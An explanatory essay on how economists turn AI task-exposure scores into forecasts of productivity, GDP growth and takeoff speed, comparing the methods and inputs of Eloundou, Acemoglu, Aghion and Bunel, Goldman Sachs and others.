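# Forecasting AI's economic impact and takeoff speed from task exposure: how the estimates can mislead

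## What the forecasts claim and the terms they use

Economists and AI researchers who forecast AI's economic impact estimate how much AI will increase an economy's output, and by when. Many of them break jobs into tasks, judge which tasks AI could speed up, and turn the count into a figure for national output. The OECD, the International Labour Organization, the IMF and the World Economic Forum rely on such task counts to describe which workers and sectors AI may affect, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026). Some forecasters also draw conclusions about "takeoff", a very rapid acceleration in AI's abilities or in economic growth.

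Forecasters can agree about the technology and still disagree enormously about its economic effect. One looks at what AI does with contracts, spreadsheets and code, concludes that it can speed up most office tasks, and expects a boom within years. Another expects a longer wait, because US manufacturing did not see gains across the sector until two to four decades after the first electric motors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites this lag from the historical literature.

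In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) collect examples of the first view. Advanced economies now grow at about 2 percent a year, but Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* gives a figure of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

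Moll and Imas do not think any of this will happen soon. They believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they doubt that it will lead to double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years, and they regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They have also bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. The main question is therefore how AI systems' ability to do tasks translates into economic output.

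Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, writes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. Moll and Imas suggest thinking about levels first, by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich in that time would take growth of only 4.7 percent a year, while becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent.

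### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary fits into one office. Take an insurer's claims department.

A **task** is a unit of work within a job, such as reading a claim and drafting the letter that accepts or refuses it. Economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks because a technology may transform one task without changing the others.

**Exposure** is the share of a job's or an economy's tasks that AI could speed up substantially at equal quality, given today's way of working. If a claims handler spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week on letters and summaries that AI could finish in half the time, and no other task qualifies, the job's exposure by working time is 30 percent.

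In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the main exposure measures and found that they assess whether automating a task is feasible. They leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely adoption is, and how fast. Some researchers therefore prefer **observed exposure**, which counts only tasks on which people have been observed using AI. The two kinds of measure can differ widely. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put observed exposure at 14 percent across US occupations, using records of work done with Anthropic's model Claude, while their assumptions for 2030 range from 20 to 50 percent, based on ratings of feasibility. Observed exposure can also miss some AI use, because someone who never opens Claude may be using another company's product all day.

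**Labor productivity** is output per hour worked. If the department used to settle 160 claims in 100 hours and now settles 200, its labor productivity has risen by 25 percent.

**Total factor productivity** (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Its growth is the part of output growth that added inputs do not explain. If the department settled those extra claims by renting a lot of computing power, its TFP rose by less than 25 percent. TFP forecasts are therefore usually smaller than labor productivity forecasts, even when the same economist derives both from the same data.

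A **general-purpose technology** spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Electricity is the standard example. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to have all three characteristics, though they find that its effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far.

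**Reorganization** means changing the order of work, who does it, who decides, and the layout or systems around it. An insurer has reorganized if it pays small claims automatically on arrival and keeps its handlers for the disputed ones, but not if its handlers just draft the same letters in half the time. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes a similar change in factories, where owners gave each machine its own electric motor and could then arrange the machines along the flow of materials.

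**Complementary investment** is the spending on reorganization, training, data and new processes that a technology needs before it delivers its full benefit. The insurer, for example, might have to clean up thirty years of policy records and retrain its letter-writers as investigators.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. This definition is vague, and people have made it precise in different ways.

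The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to something far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling would likewise come before the first two-year doubling.

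A "slow" takeoff in this sense would still be fast by recent standards. Output that doubles in four years grows at 19 percent a year, whereas at the recent world rate of about 3 percent, doubling takes more than twenty years. Even sustained growth of 15 percent, the top of Amodei's range, would take about five years to double output. History gives some support to the idea that growth accelerates in steps. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searches estimates of world output for doublings that happened without an earlier doubling at most four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and the records for the older one, around the beginning of agriculture, are sparse.

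Bostrom and Christiano are measuring different things. **Capability takeoff** is a rapid rise in what AI systems can do, which most writers expect to come from AI speeding up AI research. **Economic takeoff** is a rapid rise in the growth of total output. Tom Davidson makes the same distinction in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), where he calls the economic kind "impact takeoff" and argues that it could be slower or faster than capability takeoff. Regulation, safety concerns and other bottlenecks might keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades. Or firms might adopt systems with less delay as the systems improve, so that the economic effects arrive over a shorter period than the capabilities did.

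Christiano's test can also classify gradual progress as a fast takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which the part driven by AI grows steadily faster than the rest but remains too small to matter until late. GDP would then leap even though the technology had developed slowly. Confusion about which takeoff is meant can lead to disputes where there is no real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

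### From task scores to takeoff

Getting from a list of tasks to a claim about takeoff requires six steps.

1. **Task scores.** Raters, who may be people or AI models, decide which tasks AI could speed up. The result is a figure for exposure.
2. **Cost savings.** The forecaster estimates how much time or money AI saves on each exposed task.
3. **Output.** The forecaster weights each saving by the task's share of the economy and adds them up, which gives a one-time gain in productivity or GDP.
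4. **Date.** The forecaster assumes how many years firms will take to put AI to use on those tasks.
5. **Growth rate.** The forecaster spreads the gain over those years, or argues that further gains will keep arriving.
6. **Takeoff.** The forecaster compares the growth rate, or the share of tasks that AI can do, with some definition of takeoff.

Anthropic's *estimating productivity gains* (2025) goes through the first five. The company's researchers had Claude estimate how long the work in 100,000 conversations would have taken with and without AI, and the average time saving was about 80 percent. They matched the conversations to O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, and weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and by the occupation's share of US wages. Assuming that AI would take ten years to reach universal adoption, they estimated that it would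 raise annual labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points, or annual TFP growth by 1.1 points.

The 1.8 points a year come from spreading a one-time gain of a little under 20 percent over ten years, so the figure depends heavily on the period chosen. With no change in the AI, the same gain would add 0.9 points a year over twenty years, or 3.6 over five.

The earlier steps are just as sensitive. The news site The Decoder reported that Anthropic later cut its estimate from 1.8 points to between 1.0 and 1.2 after accounting for how often Claude succeeds at a task. The estimate fell again when the company accounted for bottleneck tasks, which limit total output however fast the other tasks become. Forecasters can also reach very different conclusions with the same method. The economist Daron Acemoglu used the same formula for TFP in 2024 as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did, and the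 MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the difference in their results to their inputs.

Korinek and colleagues run one model of the US economy three times under different assumptions to show which assumptions produce which growth rate. They attach no probabilities to the results.

| Assumptions and results for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
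| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The first three rows are assumptions, so the 15.4 percent depends on firms doing 60 percent of the affected work with AI by 2030, up from an assumed 10 percent in mid-2026. The scenarios also differ in how far AI replaces workers and how easily those workers find new jobs.

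The question of reorganization first arises with the task scores. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) observes that O\*NET necessarily describes tasks as discrete units, apart from the organization in which people perform them. A rater who works from such a list takes the present division of labor as given. The forecaster keeps that assumption when estimating cost savings, by comparing the same task with and without AI.

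Reorganization also matters when a forecaster adds up task savings to estimate the gain in output. A claims handler who drafts letters twice as fast settles no more claims if each letter still waits three days for a manager's signature. A reorganized department might need neither the letter nor the signature. The sum of the task savings can therefore overstate what the department gains today and understate what it could gain eventually.

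Reorganization affects the date most directly, because firms need time and money to rearrange their work. Any error in the date leads to an error in the growth rate, and then in conclusions about economic takeoff.

Davidson's main measure of takeoff is the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task only if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and an organization that prioritized them could finish within a year. This is a sensible way to define a capability, but it does not establish when firms will make those changes, and Davidson warns that his economic measures leave out various possible delays.

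### Two possible errors

Forecasters who leave out how firms reorganize work around AI can predict the gain too early, because they count the savings as soon as AI can do the tasks, before firms have rearranged the work. They can also underestimate the long-run gain, because they add up the savings from doing existing steps faster, when the larger gain would come from replacing those steps with different ones.

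A single forecast may contain both errors. *AI and the Economy* (2026) connects them by arguing that firms often need years or even decades to redesign their structures and processes, so the ultimate impact may be substantially larger than current productivity statistics suggest. Anthropic's researchers note that the transformative gains from electrification, computing and the internet came from reorganizing production, and they acknowledge that their own framework cannot predict which changes firms will make or how quickly.

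A forecast built on task scores does not necessarily make either error. Vendors can distribute software almost instantly over the internet, unlike electric motors, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. If it did, an early date might be about right. A firm may also look hard for a better way to organize its work and find that most of the available gain comes from doing the work faster under the existing arrangement.

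## Scoring which tasks AI can speed up

Many forecasters still use task scores from the first months after ChatGPT's release. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the work in the US economy would go faster with help from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call the results a central input to the debate about the future of work, but point out that people who reuse the scores sometimes leave out the warnings that came with them.

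### From a task list to an exposure figure

The task list comes from O\*NET. The edition that Eloundou and colleagues used has 19,265 tasks spread over 1,016 occupations. Acute care nurses set up and monitor ventilators, for example, and online merchants e-mail customers to confirm shipments. For each task, a rater chooses one of three labels:

- E0, no exposure: an LLM would save little or no time, or would make the result worse.
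- E1, direct exposure: someone using an LLM through a chat window could do the task in half the time or less.
- E2, exposure with extra software: the LLM alone would not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

The quality of the work has to stay the same, meaning the recipient would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. For E2, raters have to imagine software that may not exist yet.

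The raters were GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model, the authors, and contractors who had experience reviewing LLM output for OpenAI. The human raters knew LLMs well but had worked in few of the occupations, and the authors acknowledge that this may have biased their judgments.

The labels then become numbers. An occupation's exposure is a weighted average of its task scores:

exposure = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

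Here w is a task's weight within the occupation (the weights add up to 1), and s is its score: 1 for E1, 0 for E0, and a value δ from 0 to 1 for E2. Eloundou and colleagues gave double weight to the tasks that O\*NET lists as core. They calculated exposure with δ at 0, ½ and 1, and used ½ for their main results because E2 tasks still require investment in extra software.

With half credit, about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with more than half exposed. An LLM alone could speed up about 15 percent of all tasks. With extra software, the share rose to 47 percent based on the human ratings and 56 percent based on GPT-4's ratings.

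These results are dated because the raters had in mind the text and code models of early 2023, long before AI agents could work through a long job by themselves. Eloundou and colleagues also did not predict when anyone would use the technology.

### One claims office

Suppose an insurance claims office spends 10 hours on each file, spread over six tasks. AI can halve the time for three of the tasks and doesn't affect the other three.

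| Task | Hours per file | Exposed? | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| Reading documents | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| Drafting letters | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| Site inspection | 1.5 | No | 1.5 |
| Sign-off | 1.5 | No | 1.5 |
| Negotiation | 1 | No | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 hours | 7 |

The office's exposure is 60 percent, because the exposed tasks take 6 of the 10 hours. AI only speeds up those tasks, saving 3 hours, or 30 percent of the total. Readers can easily confuse the two figures and conclude that AI can do 60 percent of the work.

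Even in such a simple case, the exposure figure for the same office and the same AI depends on how the scorer counts. Three of the six tasks are exposed, so a scorer who gives every task the same weight gets 50 percent. If a chatbot can draft the letters, but data entry and document reading need software that connects an LLM to the insurer's records, exposure is 20 percent when tasks that need the extra software get no credit, 40 percent when they get half credit and 60 percent when they get full credit.

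### What the scorer's choices change

The credit for extra software matters just as much in the national figures. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a study from MIT, recalculates the 2023 scores with different values of δ and counts the US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5. The count is 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. Choosing δ means deciding how much a speed-up should count before anyone has built the software for it, and more evidence about AI would not settle that. A forecaster has reason to give little credit when looking two years ahead and a lot when looking twenty years ahead.

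Changing the rater can have a similar effect. In 2023, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 81 percent of the time about whether an LLM alone could halve a task's time. But both rated only about 15 percent of tasks this way, and two raters who each picked 15 percent of tasks at random would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the humans' was 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance.

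Exposure scores still vary widely between newer models. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three frontier models rate the same tasks using the same rubric. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. Their estimate of AI's effect on county employment ranged from significantly negative to slightly positive, depending on which model rated the tasks.

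Scores also change when a newer model does the scoring. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compares older and newer versions of the same model families. The older versions gave lower scores, as expected if AI is improving, but they also ranked the jobs differently. The correlation between old and new scores was 0.54 for Meta's Llama models and 0.36 for Amazon's Nova models. Some of the rise in measured exposure over time may therefore come from changing the model that does the scoring.

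Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed only if AI would cut the time it takes by at least 50 percent, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because raters find it easy to interpret and partly because they suspected that real time savings would be smaller than the raters thought. In the claims office, suppose that AI cuts the time for reading documents by 40 percent instead of half. The task no longer counts, so exposure drops from 60 to 40 percent, although the hours saved per file fall only from 3 to 2.8. Savings can also grow without changing exposure. If AI took over data entry completely, the office would save 4 hours per file instead of 3, but its exposure would still be 60 percent.

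Ratings also depend on what the rater knows about the job. A rater who sees only "reading documents" will probably call the task exposed, but may not if they know that most of those two hours go on chasing a garage for a missing invoice. *Who Counts as Exposed?* tests this by having seven models rate every O\*NET task with and without context. The context consists of news and research passages, facts about the workplace, and an instruction to split the task into parts and judge it by the part that takes up most of the time. With context, the number of workers in occupations that score above 0.5 falls from 69 million to 39 million. But the models do not get better at ranking the tasks, so the context mainly affects how high the scores are.

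Scores for individual occupations can change a lot. General pediatricians score 0.48 on the 2023 scale but 0.05 in the version of the MIT index that uses context and adjusts the scores to observed use of Claude. Court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86.

### Counting what people use

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published an alternative measure called observed exposure. They count a task if the 2023 scores rate it as feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task gets full weight when Claude does it automatically and half weight when Claude assists a person. They then average the task scores in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

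For computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94 percent and observed exposure is 33 percent. About 30 percent of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have an observed exposure of zero. If the handlers in our claims office use Claude only to help with letters, the office's observed exposure is 10 percent and its theoretical exposure is 60 percent.

Some of this gap is unused potential. Authorizing drug refills, for example, counts as fully exposed in the 2023 scores, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. They agree that an LLM could speed it up, and suggest that legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks can hold back AI use on feasible tasks.

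But the gap also depends on who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, note that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude but only 3.4 percent of US employment. Food preparation workers account for 0.7 percent of conversations and 8.8 percent of employment. Observed exposure is therefore not a simple correction to theoretical exposure.

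### What the scores leave out

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list five limits that apply to every exposure measure they reviewed. The most important here is that the scores describe the tasks of an existing, unaltered work process. Firms often adopt a powerful technology in order to change that process, and a score for a task that no longer exists says nothing about the worker who used to do it.

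In the claims office, somebody types in data because customers send paper forms. If customers filled in the details online, those two hours would disappear whether or not AI could do data entry well. The site inspection has a score of zero because an LLM cannot visit a flooded kitchen. But the office could ask customers for photographs and have AI assess them, and the inspection would then take far less time. The 60 percent is therefore neither a forecast of the office's savings nor an upper limit on them.

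In the study by Eloundou and colleagues, humans and GPT-4 tended to have trouble labeling tasks such as meetings and negotiations, where an LLM might help in theory but several people would have to change their habits first. The researchers also warn that some tasks depend on others, and that most of their analysis would be invalid if jobs do not divide into tasks.

The second limit is that the scores leave out costs, so a task can count as exposed even if AI would cost more than the worker. The third is that they leave out the likelihood of adoption. The fourth is that they are opinions about what AI can do, whether they come from experts or from AI models.

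Researchers disagree about whether exposure means a risk of automation or a chance to become more productive. Different measures can also have opposite correlations with wages. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find a correlation of −0.56 for a well-known set of automation scores from 2017 and +0.42 for the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Telemarketers and data entry workers rank near the top of the 2017 scores, while survey researchers and translators rank near the top of Eloundou and colleagues' scores.

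Researchers can fix some of these problems. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, split the O\*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks and score them for successive stages of AI, from the systems before ChatGPT to today's agents. For two of their three ratings, they also ask the models to consider economic, regulatory and organizational constraints. The resulting scores are more detailed and current, but they still describe work as firms organize it now.

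### How well scores have predicted outcomes

The longest record comes from Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, published by the Brookings Institution. They had an LLM list the tasks of each US census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010, and measured how closely the text of new patents matched those tasks. An occupation counts as more exposed when more new patents resemble its tasks.

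Exposure did predict which occupations would shrink relative to others. Occupations with average exposure one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between occupations) had employment growth 11 to 13 percentage points lower over the decade. The effect was smaller when exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could move their effort to the rest. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration offset 6 to 7 points of the difference in growth.

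This effect is real but of little use for forecasting any particular occupation. Growth rates had a standard deviation of about 75 percent, and the ten-year regressions explain only about 2 to 5 percent of the variation. The relationship was weak between 1880 and 1920, which Schmidt and colleagues attribute partly to poor occupational records and partly to technologies that may have complemented workers more. The effects also kept growing for about five decades.

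A more basic limitation for forecasting growth is that the method compares occupations with one another, so it cannot show whether a technology raised or lowered overall employment, let alone output. Success with a measure based on similarity to patents also does not establish that judgments about whether AI could halve a task's time are a good measure, because the two measure different things.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the 2023 rubric's scores and observed exposure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. They found no such relationship with the rubric alone.

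Both results warrant caution. The projections are themselves forecasts, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that past projections added little to a simple extrapolation of trends. Yin and Ogut find that the link with observed exposure shrinks by 45 percent once they reweight Claude's users to match the workforce.

In early evidence on actual employment, Dominski and colleagues find that occupations whose exposure rose more between the pre-ChatGPT stage and the agent stage did not lose employment overall from early 2023 to mid-2026. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of that increase in exposure. Most of the decline came from office and customer service jobs rather than the technical jobs where AI's capabilities had advanced the most. Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, and other researchers blame remote work or a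 slowdown that began before ChatGPT.

Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* argues that nobody can yet know whether the scores are correct, because there is no evidence to compare them with. That seems right for wages and output, but too pessimistic for AI use, which the scores predict fairly well. About 97 percent of the Claude use Massenkoff and McCrory observed was on tasks the 2023 scores rate as feasible, even though those tasks make up only a little over half of the list. Dominski and colleagues find a strong correlation between their scores and the adoption rates workers report in surveys.

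The pattern also holds across countries. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) calculated average exposure for 141 countries, using occupational scores from the International Labour Organization. Countries with higher exposure use more AI, according to data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. An increase of 0.10 in national exposure, a little under half the gap between Burundi and Luxembourg, is associated with about twelve times as much Claude use per working-age person.

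Much of this success comes from distinguishing desk work from physical work. The share of white-collar workers alone accounts for 91 percent of the variation in exposure between countries. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks differently, and its scores have a correlation of about 0.92 with the 2023 scores across all occupations. Without the tasks that require physical work, the correlation falls to around 0.4, although part of the drop may reflect the change in the set of tasks.

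Among the tasks they rate as feasible, the 2023 scores are also poor at identifying the ones people use Claude for. *Who Counts as Exposed?* finds that when one such task has observed use and another doesn't, the scores rank the used task higher only about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A forecaster can therefore rely on exposure only to show broadly where AI is likely to be used. A GDP calculation needs more than that because it multiplies by the level of exposure, which is the part that changes most with the rater, the context and the credit given for software that nobody has built.

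## Turning exposure scores into a GDP figure

To get from exposure to output, many forecasters use a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It gives the effect of a small productivity improvement in one part of an economy on the productivity of the whole. Applied to tasks, the formula is:

TFP gain ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ

Here s is a task's share of total costs, and c is the proportion by which AI cuts its cost. If a task accounts for 2 percent of all costs and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2 percent.

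Nothing else about the task matters because, in an efficient economy, firms have already divided their workers and machines among tasks so well that moving a few of them would gain nothing. A dollar saved on drafting letters is then worth about a dollar wherever the firm spends it next.

In the claims office, AI saves 30 percent of the hours on each file. Suppose every hour costs the same and wages make up 57 percent of the office's costs. The office then saves 0.30 × 0.57, or about 17 percent of its costs. If only the letter-drafting AI, which saves 10 percent of the hours, is worth paying for, the saving drops to 0.10 × 0.57, or just under 6 percent.

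Forecasters cannot do this for every task in a country because nobody has measured the saving on each one, so they multiply a few averages instead.

### Acemoglu's 0.66 percent

The best-known calculation of this kind is Daron Acemoglu's, circulated in 2024 and published in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). Aghion and Bunel (2024) break it down into four factors in *AI and Growth*.

Acemoglu starts with the share of tasks exposed to AI, measured by their contribution to GDP. He puts this at 19.9 percent, using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

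He then estimates that within ten years firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks. The number comes from a study of computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. Svanberg and colleagues found that, at current costs, US firms would benefit from using computer vision for only 23 percent of the tasks it could help with.

Acemoglu uses 27 percent as the labor saving on each task. This is the average of the gains in two experiments, 40 percent for professionals using ChatGPT and 14 percent for customer service workers with an AI assistant.

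The last factor is labor's share of costs in the exposed tasks, about 57 percent. The calculation includes this share because the experiments measure only labor savings, and firms also pay for buildings and equipment.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0070

This is a TFP gain of 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The published paper puts the gain at no more than 0.66 percent, which corresponds to a labor share of a little over 53 percent.

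GDP should rise by more than TFP. When productivity goes up, new equipment earns a higher return, so firms buy more of it. In a standard growth model, they keep buying until the return is back to normal. Output has then risen by the TFP gain divided by labor's share of income. With a TFP gain of 0.66 percent and a labor share of 0.57, GDP rises by about 1.2 percent. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports Acemoglu's own estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years.

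Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Some future gains will have to come from harder tasks, where the right decision depends heavily on context and there is no objective measure of success. Drafting a letter to a policyholder is an easy task, while deciding whether a suspicious water-damage claim is fraudulent is a hard one, because the insurer may never find out whether it was right to refuse. Allowing for hard tasks lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent, which is equivalent to cutting the average labor saving from 27 to about 22 percent.

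### The same formula with different inputs

Aghion and Bunel keep the formula and labor's share but change the other three factors. The last column shows the ten-year gain after each change is added to those above it, starting from 0.7 percent.

| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed, as a share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 4.6% |
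| Labor saving | 27% | 40% | 6.8% |

A gain of 6.8 percent over ten years is about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure. The gap comes from all three changes combined. The first triples the result, the second roughly doubles it, and the third increases it by about half.

The change in exposure is the hardest to defend. The 60 percent comes from a study that scored the abilities each job requires instead of its tasks, and Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the same percentage applies to GDP. Both task-based studies they cite give figures below 20 percent. But the human ratings from 2023 give 47 percent with full credit for extra software, and developers would have ten years to build that software. Using 47 percent instead of 60 would still give a gain of about 5.4 percent.

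Aghion and Bunel have a much better case on profitability. Acemoglu's 23 percent reflects the cost of AI at the time of the computer vision study, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel use an estimate that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which would make AI profitable for about half of the exposed tasks within ten years. More recent evidence points to even faster declines. Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, cite an estimate that better algorithms alone have cut the cost of running AI models by roughly a factor of three per year. Computing is only part of what a firm pays to use AI, but 23 percent now looks too low. Raising it to one half, with nothing else changed, would increase Acemoglu's result from 0.7 to 1.5 percent.

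The higher labor saving comes partly from a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel also use 25 percent for the customer service workers, whose gains grew over the first few months. Aghion and Bunel treat a productivity gain as an equal saving in labor cost, which slightly overstates the saving, because someone who gets 25 percent more done in an hour needs only 20 percent less time for the same work.

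Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth if every factor takes the lowest value they consider plausible, and 1.24 points if every factor takes the highest. They also make a separate estimate without task scores, by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s or digital technology did in the US around 2000. This gives 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. Those historical gains include what firms achieved by reorganizing, which may be one reason this estimate is higher.

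### How Goldman Sachs reached 7 percent

In March 2023, Goldman Sachs forecast in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, 2023) that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion. The paper also starts from O\*NET, and classifies 13 of its 39 types of work activity as exposed. It assumes that AI can handle these activities up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale. On this assumption, AI can work out the interest cost of financing a new building but cannot analyze the cost of medical care at every US hospital.

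Goldman Sachs's "The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth" concludes that AI could automate a quarter of US work. This is close to Acemoglu's 19.9 percent, so most of the disagreement about GDP must come from the later steps that convert exposure into output.

Hatzius and colleagues next sort jobs by exposure. They assume that AI replaces workers whose jobs are at least half exposed, about 7 percent of the workforce, and that most of these workers find new jobs that are only slightly less productive. Another 63 percent have partly exposed jobs and become more productive in them. The remaining 30 percent are unaffected.

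To estimate how much more productive the partly exposed workers become, they use studies of firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI. Labor productivity at these firms generally grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster after adoption. They estimate that the combined effects would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for ten years, and 1.4 points across the countries they cover. They do not explain how they convert this into a 7 percent increase in global GDP, which is about half of what 1.4 points a year would add up to over a decade.

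Most of the US gain depends on those studies of early adopters. When Hatzius and colleagues assume that AI replaces nobody, the boost falls only from 1.5 to 1.2 percentage points a year. But firms that adopted AI early may have differed from other firms in ways that also made them grow faster, and Hatzius and colleagues acknowledge that results for older AI are hard to extrapolate.

Another major difference is that Acemoglu counts only tasks where AI will be profitable within ten years, while Goldman Sachs assumes widespread adoption. Under Acemoglu's formula, if a quarter of tasks are exposed and AI is profitable for all of them, a labor saving of 27 percent raises TFP by 3.8 percent. If AI does those tasks without any human labor, the gain is 14 percent.

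The decade in Goldman Sachs' estimate also starts only once about half of businesses have adopted the technology, so the 7 percent is not a forecast for 2033. Hatzius and colleagues left the gain out of the bank's main economic forecasts because they considered it too uncertain. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* keeps the estimate that AI could automate 25 percent of work but adds dates, putting the boost to US growth at 0.4 percentage points by 2034.

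### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Newer forecasts still differ. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055, according to a table in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026). Lennox and Dixon report that the OECD's 2025 forecast is 0.4 to 1.3 percent a year over a decade for the US and the UK, depending on how quickly firms adopt AI. For Italy and Japan, where conditions are less favorable, the range is 0.2 to 0.8 percent.

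The economist Jonathan Haskel extrapolates from what firms invest in software, data and other intangible assets, and how much this has contributed to growth, rather than from task counts. In the announcement of a 2026 talk, MS2Discovery's *AI as an innovation*, his central estimate is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labor productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 points in Europe.

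The largest of these newer figures comes from Lennox and Dixon's own model of the Australian economy, published in May 2026. They find that generative AI raises GDP by 29.8 percent in the long run, which they take to be about two decades.

Lennox and Dixon's model covers 45 industries and 97 occupations. For each task, a firm chooses the cheapest of three options: a worker alone, a worker using AI, or AI and equipment without a worker. Lennox and Dixon set each option's productivity using Australian exposure scores, which rate separately how far AI could assist workers and how far it could replace them. In the main simulation, workers use AI for 46.7 percent of the tasks that people used to do alone, and AI takes over another 9.1 percent.

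Of the 29.8 points, 10.1 come directly from doing tasks more productively. The other 19.7 come from additional capital, as firms buy equipment to automate tasks and invest more generally. The 10.1 points should be compared with Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent, and they are not dramatically higher, especially since they take about twice as long to build up.

Australians would be less than 29.8 percent better off, because the equipment has to be paid for and replaced. Investment rises from 34.5 to 40.7 percent of GDP, so consumption rises by only 16.2 percent.

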